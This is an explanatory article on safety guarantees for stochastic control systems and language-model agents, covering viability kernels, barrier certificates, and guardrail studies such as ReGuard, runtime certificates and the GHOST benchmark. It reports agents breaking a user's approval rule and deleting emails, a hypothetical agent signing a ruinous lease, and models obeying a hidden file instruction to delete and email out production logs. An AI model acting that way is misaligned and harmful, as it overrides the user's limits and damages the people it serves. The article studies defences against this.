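The room can't be kept safe forever if the disturbances are normally distributed, because a normal distribution has no largest value. If the disturbances are bounded, the robust kernel may be non-empty, and the controller can keep the system safe with probability 1 from any state in it.

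Suppose a gust adds a random amount, uniformly distributed between −g and g, to the one-number system with a = 2 at each step. The robust kernel is |x| ≤ 1 − g as long as g is at most 0.5. When g is exactly 0.5, the controller can keep the system between −0.5 and 0.5 forever. When g is 0.51, the robust kernel is empty, and the system eventually fails from every starting point. Ten gusts in a row close to 0.51 carry it from 0 past 10, even if the controller pushes back as hard as it can. Such a run is very unlikely in any given ten steps, but it eventually occurs because the system runs forever.

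*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) considers systems with no choice of action, continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded constraint set, and independent disturbances that can fall arbitrarily close to any point of a closed and bounded set. It proves that such a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the constraint set contains a nonempty set that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of.

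To see why such a set is necessary, suppose there is none. Then from every state, some finite sequence of disturbances leads to failure. Slightly different disturbances from a slightly different state also lead to failure, so failure has positive probability from every state. Because the constraint set is closed and bounded, there are a number of steps m and a positive probability p such that, from any state in the set, the system fails within m steps with probability at least p. It survives each block of m steps with probability at most 1 − p, so it eventually fails with probability 1. Gao and colleagues had proved a related result for systems with a controller. Under a compactness condition, if the controller can keep the system in a set forever with positive probability, that set must contain a robust controlled invariant set.

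The probability of all-time safety can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. If g is 0.05 in the one-number system, every state with |x| ≤ 0.95 is safe forever under a suitable policy, and every state with |x| ≥ 1.05 leads to failure. Between those bounds, the outcome depends on the gusts. From 0.97, a full push leads to 0.94 plus the gust, so the system has a 60% chance of returning to the robust kernel. Such a return is possible only because of the noise, since a system without noise that has left the kernel can't re-enter it before failing.

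Wu and colleagues use this possibility to certify states outside the robust set. They first compute a set that the system never leaves, then bound the probability of reaching it safely within K steps. If each of those steps goes as required with probability at least 1 − ε, the system is safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. K doesn't grow with the operating time, because the risk ends once the system reaches the set.

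The second part of the calculation needs samples of the disturbance but not its distribution. It needs at least (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m) samples, where m is now the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate and δ is the chance that unrepresentative samples make the guarantee false. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.001 and m = 20, about 54,000 samples are enough. If K is 10, the certified probability of all-time safety is 99%.

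### Risks that shrink

All-time safety is also possible when the risk never reaches zero, provided that the risks of all the steps have a finite sum. Let ε_t be the probability of failing at step t, given that the system has survived until then. The probability that the first failure comes at step t is at most ε_t. A system that ever fails must have a first failure at some step, so

P(failure at any time) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + …

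The probability that the system ever fails is at most the sum of the individual risks (the *union bound*). If the risks are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, they sum to 1%, so the system is safe forever with a probability of at least 99%.

If the per-step risks of failure ε₁, ε₂, … have an infinite sum, failure is certain, because the probability of surviving n steps is at most e^(−(ε₁ + … + ε_n)). Failure may still take extremely long to happen. With risks of 1%, 1%/2, 1%/3 and so on, the sum grows without limit, but the system has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps, and that chance falls to half only after about 10³⁰ steps.

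Risks can shrink when a system moves away from danger. Suppose a drone starts 5 m from a cliff and flies away from it at an average of 1 m per step, while gusts add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 m to each step. After t steps, its expected distance is 5 + t metres, with a standard deviation of √t metres. The probability that it is at or beyond the cliff after a given step peaks at about 0.0004% at step 5, and these probabilities sum to about 0.002% over all steps. By the union bound, the drone avoids the cliff at every step with a probability of more than 99.99%, even though there is no limit on how strong a gust can be. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem, because the drone's distance from the cliff isn't bounded.

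### Weaker guarantees

Many systems have to stay in a bounded region despite noise with no known limit on its size. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) treats limiting the probability of failure over a finite horizon as a promising approach in such cases. However, a system can meet a guarantee such as "99% safe for the next 1,000 steps" and still be certain to fail at step 1,001.

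Another option is to limit the risk at each step. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) defines safety over a horizon by requiring the state to be in the constraint set with probability at least 1 − ε at each time separately. The probability of leaving the set at some point in the horizon can be much higher than ε. Suppose every run of 100 steps leaves the constraint set for exactly one step, at a random time. At each time 99% of the runs are in the set, but every run violates the constraint. A stricter version limits the probability of leaving at the next step to ε from every permitted state. The probability of never leaving over H steps is then at least (1 − ε)^H, so a limit of 1% per step guarantees only about a 37% chance of staying in the set for 100 steps.

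The *expected time to failure* is an average, so it doesn't show how many runs fail early. An average of 10,000 steps could mean that half the runs fail immediately and the other half last 20,000 steps. Even if the risk is the same at every step, about 63% of runs fail before the average is reached. In the example with risks of 1%, 1%/2, 1%/3 and so on, the expected time is infinite although failure is certain.

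A *stochastic barrier certificate* bounds the probability of failure over a period without simulating every possible path. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a function B that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- B is at most η at the starting state.
- B is at least ν, a larger number, at every unsafe state.
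- From any state, the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step.

Kushner proved in 1967 that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most (η + cT)/ν. The proof freezes B at its current value once the system fails. The expected value of B after T steps is at most η + cT. B is at least ν in every failed run and is never negative, so the probability of failure times ν can't exceed η + cT.

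With η = 1, ν = 100 and c = 0.01, the bound is 2% for 100 steps and 11% for 1,000. At 9,900 steps it reaches 100% and gives no information. If c is zero, the bound is 1% for any number of steps. But no certificate with c = 0 exists for a system that is certain to fail, such as the room.

Applying Kushner's theorem requires computing the expected change in B, which takes a model of the system. Majumdar and colleagues instead estimate this change from data. They let the designer set a permitted probability of failure, so that the method also covers systems that no policy can keep safe with certainty. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that several existing conditions need bounded functions, which rules out non-constant polynomials on unbounded constraint sets.

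### A false guarantee for all time

A condition on the average change of a barrier function can guarantee less than it appears to. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) included a theorem that a continuous-time system stays safe for all time with probability 1 if the expected rate of change of its barrier function h is at least −h wherever h is positive. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem using Brownian motion, the path of a particle that jitters at random with no average drift.

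Suppose the particle's position x must stay at or above zero, and let h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is greater than −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But a particle that moves this way is certain to drop below zero eventually. Five other papers had used the guarantee before it was refuted.

So and colleagues prove that a different type of barrier function, one that becomes infinite at the edge of the constraint set, does guarantee safety with probability 1. Near the edge, the average push away from danger divided by the variance of the noise must grow roughly as fast as 1/h. If the noise is constant and the push grows only as 1/√h, the system can still reach the edge, even though the push has no upper limit. Real motors have limited force, so they can meet the condition only if the noise fades near the edge.

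### A finite-horizon kernel in practice

Because *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* allows for unbounded noise, it uses a finite-horizon kernel. It defines a state as viable if some policy keeps the system within its constraints for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter in a learned model of the system. The model consists of seven neural networks, and where they disagree too much, the method treats the model as unreliable. Training repeats four steps:

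1. The networks learn to predict the next state from the data collected so far.
2. The filter trains in simulations that count entering an unreliable region as a failure.
3. A control policy trains for the task with the filter checking its actions.
4. The filtered policy collects new data from the real environment, which enlarges the region where the model is reliable and lets the next filter permit more.

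The filter earns 1 point for each safe step and loses 100 points on failure, with a discount factor of 0.99, so its score for a state lies between −100 and 100. An exact score gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure, which is 298 steps for a score of 90 and 527 steps for a score of 99. Only a score of 100 would mean that the system never fails.

The researchers tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one, a cart had to balance a pole while moving close to the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to stay upright without jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run on the cart task, and on both tasks it cut training failures by at least a factor of 100 compared with three other methods. It earned more reward than the other two safety methods on the cart task and about as much as the better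 one on the walker task. A method without safety mechanisms earned more on both.

These counts leave out the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints and which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The results also provide little evidence about long delays, because every episode ended after 500 steps and the discount factor gives the filter an average horizon of 100 steps. Changing that horizon to 50 or 200 steps made no significant difference on the cart task, perhaps because a pole that is beyond recovery soon falls too far.

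### When the model is wrong

A model's safety guarantee applies to the real system only if the model's assumptions are true. Suppose a designer assumes gusts of at most 0.05 in the one-number system and builds a filter that keeps |x| at or below 0.95. If the real limit is 0.06, the robust kernel ends at 0.94. From 0.95, a run of gusts near the limit can carry the system so far out that even a full push can't bring it back. If the policy keeps returning to 0.95, this eventually happens, so an error of 0.01 in the assumed limit reduces the probability of all-time safety from 1 to 0.

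Observation alone can't establish such a limit. If 10,000 independent measurements contain no gust above 0.05, the designer can be 95% confident only that the probability of a larger gust is below about 0.0003 per step. At ten steps per second, that still allows one every five or six minutes on average. Wu and colleagues' method also depends on such a limit, since it estimates probabilities from samples but takes the dynamics and the set of possible disturbances as known.

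Finite-horizon claims also need evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per step is below one in a hundred million, a tester would need about 300 million steps without a failure, which is nearly a year at ten steps per second.

Dyna-SAuR's filter is only as reliable as its model's predictions in the region the method treats as reliable. The researchers checked the first five models from one training run on the cart task, using two cross-sections of the state space. Every prediction they tested in that region was within 0.01 of the true next state. This supports the method on this task, but the check covers only single-step predictions, and errors can build up over a 100-step simulation.

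### The state at the end of the horizon

When noise has no known limit, it is more truthful to claim safety over a finite horizon with a stated probability. However, that claim does not cover the state in which the system is left when the horizon ends. For example, if the outside air drops to 0 °C, the room loses at least 2.3 °C a minute anywhere in the permitted range, and the heater can replace only 2 °C a minute. From 27 °C, the expected temperature falls below 23 °C after nine minutes of full heating.

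The strict all-time criterion can't distinguish this freezing day from the mild one, because the room is certain to leave the range eventually on both. A three-minute check can't either, because from 27 °C the chance of staying in range that long is above 99% on both days.

Gao and colleagues' definition of a *probabilistic controlled invariant set* does distinguish between the two days. From every state in the set, the controller must be able to keep the system in the set for N steps with a given probability, so staying within the constraints isn't enough. Whenever the controller succeeds, the system ends in a state with the same guarantee, and the controller can start again.

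On the mild day, the whole range from 23 to 28 °C meets this definition for 50 minutes with a probability of 98%. Applying the guarantee 20 times in a row gives a probability of at least 67% for 1,000 minutes. On the freezing day, no set of permitted temperatures meets the definition with a probability above 28%, even for one minute. At the lowest temperature in any such set, the expected temperature falls by at least 0.3 °C in a minute even with full heating, so the room leaves the set with a probability of at least 72%.

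## Do these ideas work for language-model agents?

The definitions carry over to language-model agents. In small simulated tasks, guardrails trained on the later consequences of actions have worked better than guardrails that judge each output alone. Guarantees are harder to get. A recent safety certificate for tool-using agents covers only a limited number of steps and assumes the agent can always stop safely. For agents that act in the open world, nobody has a reliable way to describe the state, the dynamics or the failure set.

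### States and actions for an agent that writes text

A language-model agent acts by producing text. Some of this text consists of *tool calls*, commands that a program carries out, such as sending an email or buying an item. Other text is advice that a person may or may not follow. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe both cases as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a controlled system whose true state the agent can't see directly. The terms translate as follows:

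| Term | Agent that shops for a user | Assistant that advises a driver |
|---|---|---|
| State | The user's money, income and contracts | The car's motion and the driver's willingness to listen |
| Observation | A web page as text | A description of the road as text |
| Action | Text that places an order | A sentence of advice |
| Dynamics | What the shop and the bank do with the order | What the driver does with the advice, and how the car responds |
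| Failure set | A balance below zero | A collision |

Suppose the user has $6,000 in the bank, earns $3,000 a month and needs $2,500 a month for essentials, which the agent buys in 50 orders of $50. The agent then signs a five-year car lease for $750 a month, which the user can't cancel. The monthly surplus of $500 becomes a shortfall of $250, so the money runs out after two years and about 1,200 more orders. If the user can't earn more or spend less on essentials, bankruptcy is unavoidable from the moment the agent signs.

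A guardrail that only checks whether each purchase would overdraw the account applies the rule "never enter the failure set at the next step". It approves the lease and the next 1,200 orders, then blocks an order for food. A guardrail that checks only the wording uses even less information, because the lease reads the same for a user who earns $4,000 a month and can afford it. The state has to include the lease as well as the balance, because a user with $5,000 may be getting richer or poorer depending on the lease.

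### A guardrail trained on consequences

Pandya and colleagues define safety in terms of the agent's *latent state*, an internal encoding of its recent observations and actions. Their *maximal latent safe set* is

{ z(0) : there exists a policy such that D(z(t)) is outside the failure set for every t ≥ 0 },

where z is the latent state and D translates it into a state of the world. This is the viability kernel with the agent's representation in place of the true state. If the representation leaves out the lease, one latent state can stand for both a safe and a doomed user. A stricter version of the definition covers such cases by requiring that no world state consistent with z is a failure.

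ReGuard is a safety filter made from a small language model with a billion parameters. One trained network serves as both a monitor, which scores each proposed action, and a fallback policy, which picks the action with the best score. The filter allows the agent's own action if its score is positive, and otherwise uses the fallback's action.

Most guardrails for language models have no fallback and just refuse. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusal can itself cause harm. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed and stops giving commands, the car crashes.

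They tested this in a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Every half second, the model reads a description of the car's position, two obstacles and the edges of the road, then chooses left, right or straight on. The table shows how often each fallback policy reached the goal when it steered the whole way:

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, but with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
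| Trained to copy that policy's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The second row shows that a model can learn from scores for single actions if those scores already reflect the long-term outcome. The scores in the fourth row came from a language model that was poor at judging whether an action would keep the car safe. GPT-5 might also have done better with more time to reason.

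In another test, the guardrails supervised three open-source models and intervened only when their monitors raised an alarm. One competing monitor had learned to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. When it stopped the simulation at each alarm, it had the fewest failures, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail. Giving it a fallback policy didn't help much, because it often raised the alarm too late to prevent a failure. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, without being retrained for each.

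ReGuard's monitor recognised only 56% of the actions that its own fallback couldn't recover from, and missing these is the more dangerous kind of error. It almost never rejected an action that the best fallback could have recovered from.

The shopping test is much smaller. The agent had to get a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. Suppose a cart holds six items at $20 and four at $5. Removing five of the $20 items brings the total to $40. But if the agent first removes a $5 item, the lowest total it can reach is $55, even though the cart gets cheaper with every removal. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The model that ReGuard was built from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence of improvement.

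In the third setting, the guardrail advised a driver played by another language model. The guardrail received the correct steering choice and had to phrase it persuasively. When it gave advice only at dangerous moments, the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a more stubborn driver, which did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

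The latent safe set is defined over an infinite horizon, but training uses a form of the discounted safety Bellman equation with a discount factor of 0.99. With margins of 1 before failure and −1 at failure, the exact solution marks a state as unsafe only if an unavoidable failure is at most 68 steps ahead. If each order is a step, the lease leads to bankruptcy about 1,200 steps later, so its score would be well above zero, which counts as safe. The experiments don't test delays this long. The shopping agent has five steps, and the car covers 5 m per step on a track about 90 m long.

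The value equation also averages over random outcomes. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of leading to a state worth 1 and a 1% chance of leading to a state worth −1, from which failure is certain. The average is 0.98, so the monitor approves the action. The definition would exclude that action if it had to hold for every outcome. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the trained guardrail.

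### A finite horizon and a safe way to stop

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) give a guarantee, but only over a finite horizon. They reason that an agent's tasks end, and that the harm to prevent is an irreversible action before then, such as deleting a database.

They replace the conversation with a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, such as "the agent has permission to write files" or "the user has confirmed the change". Together these facts form the state. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a person. A filter lists the permitted actions in each state. Its certificate comes from a recursion over the number of calls left:

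risk_0(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise
risk_k(s) = the largest possible expected value of risk_(k−1) at the next state.

"Largest possible" covers every permitted action and every set of transition probabilities consistent with the agent's logs. The risk is fixed at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 after a halt. If an action was never logged in a given state, the recursion uses the worst result the engineer listed as possible. The program then removes permitted actions until the risk for the whole task is within a chosen limit.

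With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the bound holds for every controller that obeys the filter, so the language model can change without a new certificate. In this respect the result resembles an invariance kernel more than a viability kernel, because every permitted choice must be safe enough. It rests on four main assumptions:

- The listed facts and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, whatever else happened in the conversation.
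- Unsafe states are permanent.
- HALT is safe from every state that isn't already unsafe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever controller makes it.

The third assumption removes the problem of unviable states. If the agent can always halt safely, every state that isn't unsafe is viable, and a filter that permits only HALT has zero risk. The remaining difficulty is permitting enough other actions for the agent to be useful.

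Baheri and Wei tested the filter on a simulated file system with a limit of ten calls per task. They built the filter from 4,000 logged runs of a careful scripted agent that never came close to causing harm. A simpler filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact also certified a risk of zero, but a hostile controller behind it caused harm every time. The new filter blocked such a controller while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action combinations.

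They then ran seven controllers behind the filter: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 models, each at two settings for randomness. In 30% of runs on average, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. At 95% confidence, this puts the average unsafe rate below 0.29% and each controller's rate below 2%.

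The largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks. The filter stopped all of them and left the model's success rate unchanged at 55.3%. For one mid-sized model, the filter raised the success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because when the filter blocked its call, the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. With one setting, the smallest model always halted and never finished a task.

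### When stopping is unsafe

In the lease example, HALT isn't safe, because the payments continue even if the agent stops as soon as it has signed. If the list of facts leaves out the lease, or the engineer marks the halted state as safe, the filter certifies an action that bankrupts the user two years later.

Some tasks are unsafe to interrupt until they are finished. Suppose an agent upgrades a hospital's booking system in four calls: it takes the system offline, replaces the files, tests them and restarts the system. Stopping after any of the first three calls leaves the booking system offline. If the agent is limited to ten calls, it has to begin the upgrade by call 7. If it begins at call 8, it reaches the limit before it can restart the system.

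A certificate for this task would need a terminal set, the states in which stopping is safe. The recursion would have to start with a risk of 1 in all other states, and HALT would no longer be available everywhere as a last resort. If "the system is offline" were just added to the unsafe states, the filter would forbid the upgrade altogether, because Baheri and Wei treat unsafe states as permanent. An engineer could instead combine the four calls into one that either completes the upgrade or restores the old version.

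In a series of tasks, each task must also end in a state from which the certificate for the next one holds. For example, an agent that keeps its write permission after one task may start the next in a riskier state.

### Unsafe text within one response

The same mathematics can also apply when the system is a single response and each step is one *token* (a word or part of a word). *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses the language model's internal encoding of the latest token as the state, and counts a response as a failure if a classifier labels it offensive. A finite horizon is natural here because every response ends.

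The paper defines dangerous states as those from which every available correction leads to failure, but its monitor predicts only what happens if the model continues with its most likely tokens. The monitor doesn't search for a safe continuation, so an alarm doesn't mean that offensive text is unavoidable. The method depends on the text still being avoidable, because it responds to an alarm by trying small changes to the encoding and keeping the one with the best predicted outcome.

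The monitor raised alarms 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. For Llama 2, it caught 98% of offensive responses but also flagged a quarter of the inoffensive ones. For prompts that had produced offensive text, steering made 54% to 85% of the new responses inoffensive, depending on the model, but the new text was often less coherent.

Karnik and Bansal tested their monitor only on offensive language. An agent can still sign a lease using polite language, so this kind of monitor doesn't replace one that tracks the consequences of tool calls.

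### Rules that stop applying

An agent can also fail when a safe action is available and the user has already told it which one to take. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies at first, but when the user asks it to continue after many unrelated exchanges, it deletes emails without asking.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built 103 scenarios of this kind, none of which involves an attack. Each has four versions, with either a short history or a long one of about 6,000 tokens, and with or without a reminder of the rule when the task resumes. A run counts as a GHOST event if, after a long history, the agent breaks the rule while finishing the task without a reminder but finishes the same task safely with one.

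GPT-5.5 did this in 11.5% of cases. It finished tasks unsafely in 12.4% of runs with a long history and no reminder, compared with 1.0% in each of the other three versions. Across seven models, GHOST event rates ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

Shen and colleagues warn that repeated risks of this kind can eventually make a violation certain, but their benchmark doesn't show whether the risk recurs this way. A rate of 11.5% could mean that every scenario carries a similar risk, which would make a violation about 70% likely over ten resumed tasks. It could also mean that about 12 scenarios always fail and the other 91 never do.

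The reminder changes neither the outside world nor the available actions, so the states are viable and the fault lies in the policy. Shen and colleagues' remedy keeps the rules outside the conversation. One component stores each rule and restates it when a related task resumes, and another checks every proposed call against the stored rules. With both in place, GPT-5.5 had no GHOST events in 515 paired runs, and its rate of safe completion rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. The check can't enforce a rule that the first component failed to store. It also can't detect that a permitted action will make a later violation unavoidable, unless a rule covers that case.

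### Plans with an end date

A finite horizon also appears in a proposal by David Dalrymple (davidad) for AI systems far more capable than these agents. He set it out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which he has since marked as largely outdated, and in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). A powerful system would stay isolated from the outside world, and people would take from it only plans for limited tasks over a finite period. Each plan would come with a proof that it meets a safety specification bounding the probability of catastrophe.

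Each plan would include a shutdown timer, and nothing that happens after the timer expires would affect the plan's score. This is meant to weaken the incentive to seek power, since taking control of resources would help the system only if it improved the score before the deadline. People could also change course when each plan ends. For the top-level plan, davidad suggests a time limit measured in decades.

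Neither text requires the final state to be one from which people could avoid catastrophe, though some of the other conditions come close. *A list of core AI safety problems* says the specification must be good enough for most humans to remain physically and mentally intact, so that they can change course. It also scores the whole sequence of events rather than just the outcome, and penalises departures from what would have happened without powerful AI.

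These conditions can still let through a plan that ends in an unviable state. Dalrymple mentions supplying clean water as one of the limited tasks. Suppose a city takes 10 units of water a year from an aquifer that holds 100, and rain puts back 2. A ten-year plan supplies everyone throughout and ends with 20 units, enough for another two and a half years. If a desalination plant takes five years to build and the city can't reduce its use, a shortage is already unavoidable when the timer expires. The penalty for departures doesn't help if the city was already pumping at that rate. This plan even scores better than one that starts building the plant, because the plant's costs fall within the ten years and its benefits come later.

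A terminal condition would rule the plan out, for example by requiring either at least 40 units in the aquifer at the end or a plant that will open in time. But requiring that no catastrophe ever happen afterwards would bring back the incentive that the timer is meant to remove, since the surest way to meet that condition might be to control what people do next. Viability is a weaker condition, which requires only that people still have some way to stay safe and leaves them free to choose whether to take it.

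The research programme that grew out of the proposal, funded by the British research agency ARIA, has changed direction. According to *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), it first aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". Its team now considers timely international agreement less likely and concentrates on tools for mathematical modelling and verification. One kind of specification the team wants to support is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. In the water example, doing nothing also drains the aquifer, so a plan could meet such a limit and still leave the city without water.

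### What the designer has to know

*No agreed state.* A handful of facts may be enough to describe the state of a file system, but nobody knows which facts matter for an agent that can browse the web, write to strangers and hire people. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) therefore argues that state-based criteria are impractical for existential risks in open-ended environments. It proposes judging sequences of actions instead, since the agent can observe its own actions directly, and prohibiting sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions. This avoids defining a state, but it also discards information that can determine whether an action is safe. The lease, for example, takes only one action, and whether that action is fatal or harmless depends on the user.

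Logs can reveal some missing facts. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helped to predict the next one when it shouldn't have. After they removed the user's confirmation from the list of facts, the test detected a problem in four of the seven state-action combinations that had enough data. The test can only examine situations that occur in the logs, so it can show that a list of facts is inadequate but can't show that it is complete.

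Language-model agents lack a reliable model of how their actions change the environment. Pandya and colleagues' method needs a simulator that predicts consequences correctly, which they acknowledge is an open problem in many domains. Baheri and Wei's method needs a full list of what each call can return, and a single missing result breaks the guarantee. Their fourth assumption also excludes environments that adapt to the agent, such as a seller who learns which model is bargaining and changes tactics.

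Small modelling errors limit the number of calls over which Baheri and Wei's risk bound is useful. If the earlier conversation can change the next-state probabilities by up to η in total (summing the absolute changes), the bound rises by as much as Tη/2 over T calls. With η = 0.02, the increase can reach 10 percentage points over ten calls and 100 percentage points over 100 calls, when the bound may give no information.

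*Failure sets that are hard to specify.* A budget of $50 is easy to specify, but Dalrymple acknowledges that the absence of catastrophe is not. One reader of his list gave the example of AI-generated persuasion that leaves people unable to reason well, and asked how anyone could define it without first settling what counts as good reasoning. Dalrymple answers that people should settle such value judgements when they write the specification, so that the proof covers only factual claims about a plan. They would still have to define failure broadly enough to cover the real harms, but not so broadly that no plan qualifies.

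These obstacles are smaller when the designer can restrict what the agent can do. Suppose the user's bank lets the agent commit to at most $500 a month beyond the essentials. As long as the user's income and other costs stay the same, nothing the agent buys can bankrupt the user, and the bank doesn't need to predict what the language model will do.
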